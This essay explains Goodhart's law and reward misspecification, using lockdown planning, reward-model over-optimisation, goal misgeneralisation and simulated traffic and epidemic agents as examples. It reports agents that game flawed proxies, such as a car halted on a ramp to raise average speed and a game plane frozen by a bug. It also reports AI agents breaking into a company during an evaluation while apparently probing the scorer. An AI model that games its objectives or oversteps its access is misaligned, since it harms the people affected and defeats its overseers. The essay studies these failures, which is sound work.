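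Whether a system counts as hacking therefore depends on which base policy the designer picks. If the city had started in a total lockdown, no policy could do worse, so even a system that kept everyone indoors would not count as hacking. If movement had never varied, the correlation could not be calculated. The definition also allows the proxy and the true objective to differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches.

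### How optimisation leaves the familiar range

People optimise because ordinary behaviour, the base policy, scores too low. High scores are rare under that policy, so raising the score means making rare situations common. If a council adopts the best-scoring of a thousand plans of the kind its officials normally write, it gets a plan they would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

A system that learns step by step can go much further, because each step starts where the last one ended. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this drift in language models with the KL divergence, which is zero when two patterns of behaviour are identical and grows as they differ. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only about 10. Under reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts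 its behaviour to earn more reward, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Optimisation also favours policies that the proxy overrates, because it selects for a high score whether or not the policy is good. Designers will probably have noticed and corrected any large overestimate in familiar situations, so most of the large ones that remain are in situations nobody has examined. In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, automated cars trained to raise average speed blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

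A policy can leave the familiar range without doing harm. The first vaccine was well outside medicine's previous experience, and fewer deaths still meant better lives. But the council's correlation of 0.99 is no evidence either way about a policy unlike any in its records.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relationship between a proxy and a goal can break down under optimisation, and several can happen at once.

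**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a council pilots a hundred befriending schemes for lonely residents, surveys twenty people in each, and expands the scheme with the largest rise in life satisfaction. That scheme is probably good, but probably also lucky in who answered the survey. After the expansion, the luck disappears and the benefit looks smaller. Any inexact measure has this problem, so a designer can reduce it but not remove it.

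**Extremal Goodhart** happens when selection pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. A straight line fitted to the city's ordinary weeks would show welfare rising by about 0.17 for each life-year saved. The line fits well between 80 and 100 per cent of movement, where the curve hardly bends, but extending it to zero losses gives a welfare of about 5,360, when the true figure is 0.

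The other cause is a change of regime, in which a relationship that was correct within the observed range is replaced by a different one. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Similarly, a life-satisfaction survey might be accurate until residents begin to fear punishment for complaining, after which a high score may be a sign of fear.

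*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

**Causal Goodhart** comes from intervening on something that was only a sign of the goal. Suppose residents who visit parks often are healthier, but only because free time both improves their health and lets them visit more. If a council ordered everyone to visit twice a week, visits would rise, but no one would have more free time, and health might not improve at all. In another version, the council interferes with a link between the goal and the measure. Less illness normally means fewer ambulance calls and so fewer recorded emergencies, but the council could also lower that record by making ambulances harder to call, without reducing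 illness.

In both examples, the proxy can fail without an extreme policy. Even a small increase in compulsory park visits fails, whereas a small cut in movement helped the model city. The proxy can also fail even if the council fully understands the causes beforehand, because the council's own action breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills, although enough windmills will slow the wind.

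In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic forecasting, now known as the **Lucas critique**. A statistical relationship between economic quantities partly reflects how people behave under the current policy. If the government changes the policy, people change their expectations and plans, so the old relationship is a poor guide to the new policy's effects. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes Goodhart's law as closely related to this critique.

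A partial curfew shows how large the error can be. Suppose residents spread their trips evenly over the week, and the number of infectious meetings on any day is proportional to the square of the number of trips. If the council closes the city for three days a week and assumes that behaviour on the other four won't change, it will forecast a 43 per cent fall in meetings. But if residents move all their trips to the open days, each of those days will have 1.75 times as many trips and about three times as many meetings, so the weekly total will rise by 75 per cent.

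The residents still need groceries; they are not trying to defeat the council. The Lucas critique is narrower than causal Goodhart in one respect, because it depends on people changing their plans, and the compulsory park visits fail even if nobody does. Economists responded to Lucas by trying to model what a policy change would leave unaffected, chiefly people's preferences. Confinement might change those too, if it lasted long enough for people to adapt.

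**Adversarial Goodhart** involves someone with their own goals. Suppose a council pays hospitals for every surgical patient who is alive after thirty days. A hospital can earn the money by operating better, turning away the frailest patients, or keeping dying patients on life support until the thirty-first day. Manheim and Garrabrant call responses to badly designed incentives cobra effects, after a story they describe as "supposed", in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

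An adversary can also exploit a council's choices without any bounty. A contractor who knows the council will fund the best-scoring pilot can design its pilots to earn most when the score overstates the benefit. Even if profit is unrelated to measured benefit across all its pilots, those the council selects will often have overstated scores and so will often be profitable.

Surveying more residents reduces the noise behind regressional Goodhart but does little about the other variants. The council would need observations from below 0.75 to discover that welfare reverses there, and it would have to compel some park visits and compare the results to discover that compulsory visits do nothing. Even a trial may not show how a contractor or hospital with something to gain will behave, because it may change its behaviour afterwards.

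### Selection from noisy scores

The loss from ordinary noise is easy to calculate. Suppose the proxy for each policy equals its true gain plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then

expected true gain = proxy gain × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true gains across the available policies and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of any measured advantage is real on average, so a policy with a proxy gain of 2 has an expected true gain of 1. The council is disappointed but not harmed. A policy with a proxy gain of 4 has an expected true gain of 2, so choosing higher scores always helps.

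*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to correct, because Bayesian reasoning does it. The correction lowers the gain the council expects, but it can change the council's choice only if some options are measured with more noise than others. Suppose V is 1, and one scheme shows a gain of 2 in a small survey with a noise variance of 1, while another shows a gain of 1.5 in a larger survey with a noise variance of 0.2. The expected true gains are 1 and 1.25, so the council should prefer the second scheme, despite its lower score.

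These results depend on the errors following a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. When errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores come mostly from large errors.

A hypothetical software fault has a similar effect over the relevant range. Suppose true gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the council's forecasts are exact, except that a fault adds 100 to the score of one policy in 10,000, chosen at random.

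| Policies the council keeps | Share affected by the fault | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 2 | 0.4% | 2.36 |
| Score above 3 | 7% | 3.06 |
| Score above 4 | 76% | 1.02 |
| Score above 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Raising the threshold helps until it reaches about 3, but raising it further removes nearly all the benefit. Genuine gains above 5 are so rare that almost everything scoring that high has the fault, which is unrelated to quality.

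*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one, and the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected true value of the options that pass the threshold returns to the average over all options as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is still independent but its tail is light enough, and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

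"Catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up no better than average. A council that raised its threshold from 3 to 5 would lose almost everything it had gained, which is harm compared with staying at 3, but it would do no worse than if it had picked a policy at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly distinguish over-optimisation that is useless from over-optimisation that is worse than stopping earlier. In their mildest case with a fairly heavy tail, where the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises to a plateau. When the error follows a power law, which has a much thicker tail, the correlation between score and goal can become negative among the top scorers.

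They also give a rough rule for such cases. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive; at 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. So even a correlation as high as the council's would support choosing from a fairly large group of good policies, but not insisting on the best one.

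Selection does worse than chance only if the large overestimates fall mainly on bad policies. Suppose the software fault affects only plans that close the city, because the forecasts leave out deaths at home, and each of those plans has a true gain of −5. The policies scoring above 5 then have an average true gain of about −5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited if extreme errors become more likely as the true value gets worse, even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

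Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out an example in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. For a high threshold m on the proxy, the expected goal is approximately

(η / m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and b describes the tail, a larger b meaning a lighter one. With η at 1 and m at 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.001 if b is 4. The lighter tail is worse here, because a huge error then occurs only when the goal is even closer to zero.

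Dependence does not always have this effect. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the relationship between proxy and goal is a straight line, even when the goal and the error are correlated. A strong enough negative correlation can make the line slope downwards, but then the proxy would mislead the council from its first small trial. Proxies like the death count are more dangerous because they help in ordinary conditions and reverse at the extremes.

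### A reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted

Optimisation applies a reward function to situations its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the function is evidence of what the designer wants only in the situations they had in mind when writing it, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a definition of what they want.

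In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and for keeping off the grass. Her reward function doesn't account for lava because she never expected any, so a robot that optimises this function literally may drive straight into it. But a function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lawns and paths, where there is no lava, so her choice of function is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

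Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a probability model. A designer is more likely to write a given reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment the designer has in mind:

probability of writing the proxy ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

β measures how good the designer is at designing the function. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the function to what the designer may have wanted. A listener makes the same kind of inference when they hear "some of the apples are red" and conclude that not all of them are.

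The city council's instruction to minimise deaths fits this pattern. Suppose a planner starts with even odds on whether the council cares only about deaths or also cares about free movement. If the council was thinking only of speed limits and ventilation, it would have written the same instruction in either case, so the odds stay even. Now suppose the council had considered curfews, and that the chance of it writing the instruction was 95 per cent if it cared only about deaths and 5 per cent if it also cared about movement. The instruction would then lower the probability that the council cares about movement from 50 to 5 per cent. A planner that imposes a curfew because of the instruction is behaving as if the council had considered curfews and accepted them.

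In a simulated grid, lava appeared only after training. A robot using this inference went around the lava, while one that took the reward function literally went through it. Another test used two sensors whose terrain readings always matched during training but differed afterward. The designer's function happened to rely on one of them, so the literal robot followed that sensor to squares that the other identified as grass. The robot using the inference went to a target where the two readings matched.

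The inference leaves the robot uncertain, and how it acts on that uncertainty is a separate design choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot averse to risk. A planner that instead maximised expected welfare might still impose a curfew at 50:50 odds if the possible gain looked large enough. The method also needs the right answer to be among the possibilities the robot considers. If none of them gives any weight to movement, the planner can't become uncertain about whether movement matters.

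### Learned proxies and over-optimisation

Designers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead of writing a reward function. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a **reward model** to predict which answer a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and it learns mainly from the kind of answers the original language model produced.

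Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments are the best-known measurements of what happens as a proxy is optimised. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced them with those of a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the gold model, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

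For picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and, if the curve holds that far, returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, so it made a genuine prediction. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve with a similar rise and fall.

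Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more, which Gao and colleagues had not expected.

Simple noise could not have produced the fall, since with normally distributed noise a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which the model being trained manipulates its proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it. The experiments also don't measure any difference between the gold model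 and what people want.

Heavy-tailed errors are another possible explanation, and Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. They also searched directly for text that the larger model overrated. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, one set was ambiguous, and the search found no enormous scores. If the tails are light, independent errors should not make the true score fall. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make an answer worse. But they could not search all possible text, and Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

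*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of how poorly reward models can generalise. It tested leading reward models on inputs that had been changed, for example by rewording, in ways that should not have affected which answer was better. The models became much less accurate, and on some changes they did worse than guessing. Training a model to give similar scores to paraphrases also made it more reliable under other kinds of change, so at least some of the weakness can be fixed.

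Accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't fully predict how well a reward model will work in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to produce. A reward model that works well for one language model can therefore work badly for another. Its usefulness, like the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, depends on the behaviour being scored.

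### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function, as the planner did when it learned to empty the streets instead of preventing deaths. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from over-optimisation of a reward model, which depends on a flaw in the proxy.

The classic experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had always been for reaching the coin, but going right had earned the same reward during training, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal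 over going right.

Training the street-emptying planner on a few cities where empty streets lead to deaths might not correct it, because failures in rare cases barely lower the average result it is trained to maximise. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training for the best average can leave a misgeneralised goal in place, and that minimising the agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable result prevents this. In their grid-world experiments, methods that focused on situations with large shortfalls were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

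An agent can also pursue an assigned task beyond its intended scope. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Because their objective was to do well on a test, the incident is evidence about agents exceeding their limits rather than about welfare proxies.

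## Simulated planners that restrict movement in traffic and epidemics

The formal results show that a proxy can favour an extreme policy, but not that a trained agent would find one. To test that, researchers have to let an agent try policies many thousands of times without harming anyone, so they use simulators. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on flawed proxies, then scored the resulting policies with a second formula that represented the true objective.

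They wanted to know whether optimising a flawed proxy more strongly does more harm. They varied optimisation strength mainly by changing the size of the neural network that controlled each agent, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulator. A larger network can represent more complicated policies, so training searches a wider range of them.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

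The first simulator models motorway traffic, where the agent drives a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, the agent sets a town's Covid-19 restrictions. The third models a patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies with three kinds of flaw. Some include the right objectives but give them the wrong weights. Others replace a quantity with a seemingly equivalent one, such as using average speed instead of journey time. One measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitored speeds only on motorways might push congestion into side streets.

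| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True score fell as models grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
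| Epidemic | No weight on political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true score fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes **phase transitions**. Models below a certain size behave acceptably, but larger ones adopt a different kind of policy, and the proxy score jumps while the true score drops. A designer who tested only the smaller models would have had little warning of the drop.

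The evidence for suddenness is weaker than the evidence for harm. Pan and colleagues collected 23 clearly good or bad policies for the case where average speed replaced commute time, 7 of them bad, and 13 for the epidemic, 6 of them bad. With so few points, a steep but gradual decline could look like a jump.

Factors other than model size also affected the true score. In Riverraid, where larger models did no harm, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true score and then lowered it. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score. More testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic simulation.

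The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the ordinary game score. The proxy worked well because larger models flew more skilfully and earned points by surviving to pass checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on. As with the stay-at-home order, preventing movement scored very well on the proxy, because a motionless plane neither crashes nor needs to shoot.

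Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on which objective the researchers called true. Larger models lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger models' treatment cost more overall, and it counted as a failure because the true objective was to keep costs down, as a patient with little money might want. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true objective and a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin, so a safe but expensive treatment could succeed in their study.

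### The car that never merged

In the traffic case that comes closest to confinement, cars on a ramp had to join a busy motorway. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models drove their car into the traffic, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models kept the car stopped on the ramp.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, everyone slows down a little, and all 21 average 80 kilometres an hour. If it stops, the other 20 can drive at 90. The average speed of all 21 is then about 86, counting the stopped car as zero, so stopping scores higher on the proxy.

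Over ten kilometres, each of the 20 drivers saves 50 seconds, or about 17 minutes in total. Once the stopped car has been delayed by more than that, the average commute is longer than if the car had merged, and it keeps growing for as long as the car waits. The car's effect on average speed stays the same however long it waits, because its speed is always counted as zero.

This proxy measured only movement, which the council's death count had left out. It failed because an average can rise when a few people lose all their movement and many others gain a little. Adding an omitted attribute to a measure therefore may not protect everyone who values that attribute. For example, a city that maximised total kilometres walked might still lock slow walkers indoors if they held up everyone else.

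Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies had been bad from the start. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true scores over 30 runs, once with an agent from early in training and once with the agent that had the best proxy score. Most of the correlations were clearly positive, including in cases where the true score later fell, but the correlation in the merging case was negative.

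Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for average speed in the same simulator. They sampled situations from a policy trained to imitate human driving, in which cars nearly always merge and faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. Pan and colleagues instead sampled from agents already being trained on the proxy. A designer who looked at ordinary traffic would have thought average speed a sensible measure, but could have discovered the problem by looking at the agents' own runs.

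Pan and colleagues tried to detect such failures automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller model that people had judged acceptable. They rated each detector by how often it gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 53 per cent in the merging case and 45 per cent in the epidemic, while another scored 71 and 88 per cent. Every detector they tried scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

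### An epidemic planner that acted early

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) built the epidemic simulator, which they describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. Its standard town has 1,000 people, simulated hour by hour, who go to work, school, shops and hair salons and may infect those they meet. Each day the agent sees test results and hospital numbers, but not the true number of infections. It can then raise, lower or keep the stage of restrictions, which ranges from 0 (none) to 4.

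Kompella and colleagues wrote a reward for their own experiments, which comes to

reward = −0.4 × (share by which critical patients exceed hospital capacity) − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5

with a further small penalty for changing the stage. The town has ten hospital beds. A day at stage 4 costs 0.1, the same as a day with two and a half critical patients too many. Deaths do not appear in the formula at all, and critical patients cost nothing while there are beds for them. Kompella and colleagues call the scale for the stages arbitrary, and they think real policymakers should replace it with the actual economic costs.

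An agent trained on this reward did better than the hand-written policies on every measure compared. One of those policies went to stage 4 for a month and then relaxed by one stage every ten days. The agent also worked in a town of 10,000 people. The reward gave the agent an incentive to reopen, so it did not keep the town at stage 4.

Stage 4 closes schools, offices, hair salons and most shops, bans gatherings and reduces contact elsewhere by 70 per cent. People who have tested positive are told to stay at home, but healthy people may still go out, and grocery stores stay open. No agent in this simulator could have ordered everyone indoors, even if doing so would have scored well on its proxy. An experiment with these five stages can show an agent choosing too much or too little restriction, but the most extreme policy available to the agent is one that many real governments adopted.

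How much a planner restricts people also depends on what else it can do. Kompella and colleagues found that the best strategy against the disease was to test everyone every day and isolate only those who tested positive, though they thought this impractical except in very isolated communities. A planner that could test this way would have much less reason to restrict healthy people.

Pan and colleagues used the simulator with their own rewards. Their true objective combined public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. The larger model imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both average intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low.

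This was a success on the two things the proxy measured, and residents who cared only about their health and how often they could go out might have preferred the larger model. It counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues' true objective penalizes strict rules when the public can see few signs of infection. They argue that such rules could provoke unrest.

It is reasonable to penalise early restrictions. A government that closes schools while the hospitals are nearly empty may lose the support it needs to close them again later, and people may object to restrictions they see no reason for, even if the restrictions work. The result is evidence that a stronger optimiser neglects an attribute left out of its objective. The stronger optimiser restricted people sooner but kept the restrictions low on average, so the experiment is not evidence that stronger optimisers confine people more, or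 that an AI system chose lockdown over freedom.

### How much worse than ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues judged how bad these policies were by comparing them with ordinary behaviour. Their base policy for traffic imitates a standard model of human driving. Their base policy for the epidemic imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments used, so it already includes restrictions. The table gives median true scores over five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

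| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three simulators, training on the proxy gave a worse result than leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged, which meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The loss was also larger than the possible gain. In traffic, training on the proxy lowered the true score by 55.1 thousand, about 41 times the largest possible gain of 1.35 thousand. In the epidemic, the loss was 17.31 and the largest possible gain was 9.61.

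We cannot compare scores between simulators because each uses its own units. The traffic score also depends on how long the simulation runs, since the stopped cars' journey times keep growing until it ends. The epidemic scores include political cost, so we cannot tell from −29.57 how many people died or how long the restrictions lasted.

### Putting the trade-off into words

The researchers wrote the true objectives in these experiments as formulas, but a real council would have to find a way to explain what it wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested whether a language model could turn a written description into a suitable reward function for the traffic, insulin and epidemic simulators. For the epidemic, they used two true objectives from Pan and colleagues. One balances the strictness of the rules against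 infections, while the other favours a strict and steady lockdown even when infections are low.

The simplest approach was to ask a language model to write the reward function. The paper's own method, EARS, has two stages. In the first, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and they agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the rules. In the second, the method generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, and someone says which is better. For example, they might compare few critical patients under a long, strict lockdown with more patients under looser rules. The answers determine the weight on each feature, and therefore how large a reduction in critical cases would justify a stricter lockdown. The method can learn these weights without simulating or observing an epidemic.

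In the version that used only written descriptions, a language model made these choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ranked 500 simulated epidemics by the learned reward and by the true one, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means they were identical. The methods that worked from a description scored between 0.58 and 0.74 for the objective that favours strict lockdown. None of them scored above 0.43 for the balanced objective, even when a model that had seen the true formula wrote the description.

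A wish for strict rules seems easier to convey than a wish for balance, perhaps because balance requires the reader to know how much of one thing to trade for another. These results are averages over only three attempts, and no human stakeholders took part. The 500 epidemics also came from agents being trained on the true objective, so good agreement on them does not guarantee a good policy once a planner optimises the learned reward.

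### The price of a week of lockdown

The balance matters because a planner can recommend almost any lockdown policy, depending on how heavily its objective penalises lockdown. Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020) state their penalty explicitly in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled India as 640 districts averaging 2 million people each, and trained an agent to decide each week which districts to lock down. During a lockdown nobody enters or leaves the district, and only about 1 per cent of its residents come into contact with others on any day. This is much closer to general confinement than stage 4 is.

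The planner's reward penalizes a week of lockdown in an average district of 2 million people as much as 0.4 infections or 0.15 deaths. One death therefore outweighs six and a half weeks of lockdown for the whole district, or 250,000 years of confinement summed across its residents. One infection counts as much as about 100,000 years, though most infected people in the model recover.

Even with these weights, the agent did not close the whole country for good. It locked down about 380 districts early on, relaxed slowly, and later used short lockdowns where new cases appeared. It left a district open if nobody there had symptoms, whatever was happening elsewhere. Khadilkar and colleagues compared this with simple rules that closed a district whenever symptoms passed a fixed level. One of those rules kept between 180 and 315 districts closed throughout the year. The learned policy led to fewer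 lockdowns, infections and deaths. When the agent could also choose a 90 per cent lockdown, it fully locked down only about 250 districts.

The agent could reopen because an early lockdown nearly eliminated the disease, after which further weeks of confinement saved almost nobody. If the danger had been permanent, like road accidents, the same weighting of deaths against confinement would have justified keeping people confined for as long as this prevented at least one death every six weeks.

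Khadilkar and colleagues say that users can change all the costs, and they warn against using the results out of context to design public policy. The table shows how much the choice of costs affects the number of deaths that a week's lockdown of 2 million people would have to prevent to be worthwhile. The first row uses a cost from their study, and the other rows use invented ones.

| Price put on the lockdown | Deaths a week's lockdown must prevent |
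|---|---|
| Khadilkar and colleagues' penalty for deaths | 0.15 |
| Life satisfaction falls by 0.5 points; a death loses ten years at 7 points | 275 |
| A week in lockdown is worth five-sixths of a normal week; a death loses ten years | 641 |
| Half of output stops; a life is worth 20 years of average output | 962 |

The lowest and highest thresholds differ by a factor of more than 6,000. A lockdown that prevented ten deaths a week would be an obvious success at the first price and a serious mistake at any of the others. Every row assumes the same disease and restrictions, so people who disagree about lockdown may agree completely about the epidemiology.

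In *Modeling and Optimization of Epidemiological Control Policies Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Rao, then at a high school in New Jersey, trained two agents on a simple simulated epidemic with different weights on infections and the economy. The agent with balanced weights began with ten days of lockdown, then repeated a cycle of three days of lockdown and one day without restrictions. The agent that favoured the economy alternated ten days of lockdown with twenty days without restrictions. Economic activity averaged about 40 per cent of normal under the first agent's policy and 60 per cent under the second's.

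The extra lockdown did not reduce deaths, which were the same in both simulations. The stricter agent only delayed the infections, and not by much. A quarter of the population had caught the disease after 80 days instead of 75. A delay can save lives if it gives hospitals or vaccine makers time, but Rao's model has no vaccine.

### Economists' planning models

Economists worked on the same problem from the first months of the pandemic, usually by calculating the best policy from a set of equations instead of training an agent. *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2020) models a planner who wants to limit deaths and lost output. The population is divided into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. A person in lockdown produces nothing, and each death has a fixed cost based on the value of a statistical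 life, which is inferred from choices that show how much people would pay to reduce risks of death.

Alvarez and colleagues' main case starts with 1 per cent of the population infected and lets recovered people return to work after a test. The best policy introduces a severe lockdown two weeks after the outbreak, which covers 60 per cent of the population after a month and falls to 20 per cent after three months. How strict the lockdown is depends on the value placed on a life and on how quickly the death rate rises as more people fall ill. They exclude a total lockdown from the policies the planner can choose, because they assume that some essential work, such as food and energy production, has to continue.

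*A Multi-Risk SIR Model with Optimally Targeted Lockdown* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2020) lets the planner treat age groups differently. In the model, most of the benefit of targeting comes from a stricter lockdown for people over 65. Keeping deaths below 0.2 per cent of adults costs about 37 per cent of a year's output under the best uniform policy and about 25 per cent under the targeted one. Under the targeted policy, younger people can return to work sooner, while the oldest group stays in strict lockdown until a vaccine arrives, which the model assumes takes about a year and a half.

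Older people face by far the greatest danger from the virus, so protecting them saves the most lives. But the result also depends on how the model measures the cost of confining them. That cost is lost output, and few people over 65 have jobs, so keeping a retired woman away from her grandchildren for eighteen months adds almost nothing to it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that confining a worker for a year loses 1 unit of output and confining an older person loses 0.25. If we also count a year of anyone's freedom as 0.3, the loss rises by 30 per cent for the worker and by 120 per cent for the older person. Strict lockdown for the oldest group might still be best, but the case for it would be much weaker. Of the economists' results described here, strict lockdown for the oldest group comes closest to an extreme policy caused partly by an omitted attribute.

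Layard, Clark and colleagues (2020) count a wider range of losses in *When to Release the Lockdown?*, which uses WELLBYs to compare dates for ending the British lockdown. Release improves incomes, employment, mental health, schooling and confidence in government, but it increases Covid deaths, road deaths, commuting, air pollution and carbon emissions. On their illustrative figures, the benefits of release began to outweigh the harms around the beginning of June 2020.

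Because life satisfaction covers so much, the retired woman's loneliness can count in this calculation even though she earns nothing. But several of the benefits it includes for lockdown are unrelated to the virus. Even after the last infection, keeping people at home would still prevent road deaths and spare them the commute. In 2020 those benefits were small compared with the losses. A planner that counted the same benefits and losses, and found a way to make confinement less unpleasant, would have a reason to continue the lockdown after the epidemic ended.

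None of these three models includes a separate value for liberty. The models by Alvarez et al. and Acemoglu et al. count the loss of freedom only through lost work, while the model by Layard et al. counts it only through its effects on how people feel and live.

### Later criticism of the models

In the planning models of Alvarez and colleagues and of Acemoglu and colleagues, people reduce their contacts because the government tells them to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone records to compare American businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60 per cent, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that, because most people were already staying away by choice.

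Accounting for people who would stay at home without an order lowers the order's estimated benefit, because many of the infections it appears to prevent would not have happened anyway. It also lowers the estimated burden, since the order takes little from those people. Those who still want to go out lose the most, but their loss is hard to see in an average, as it was for the car on the ramp.

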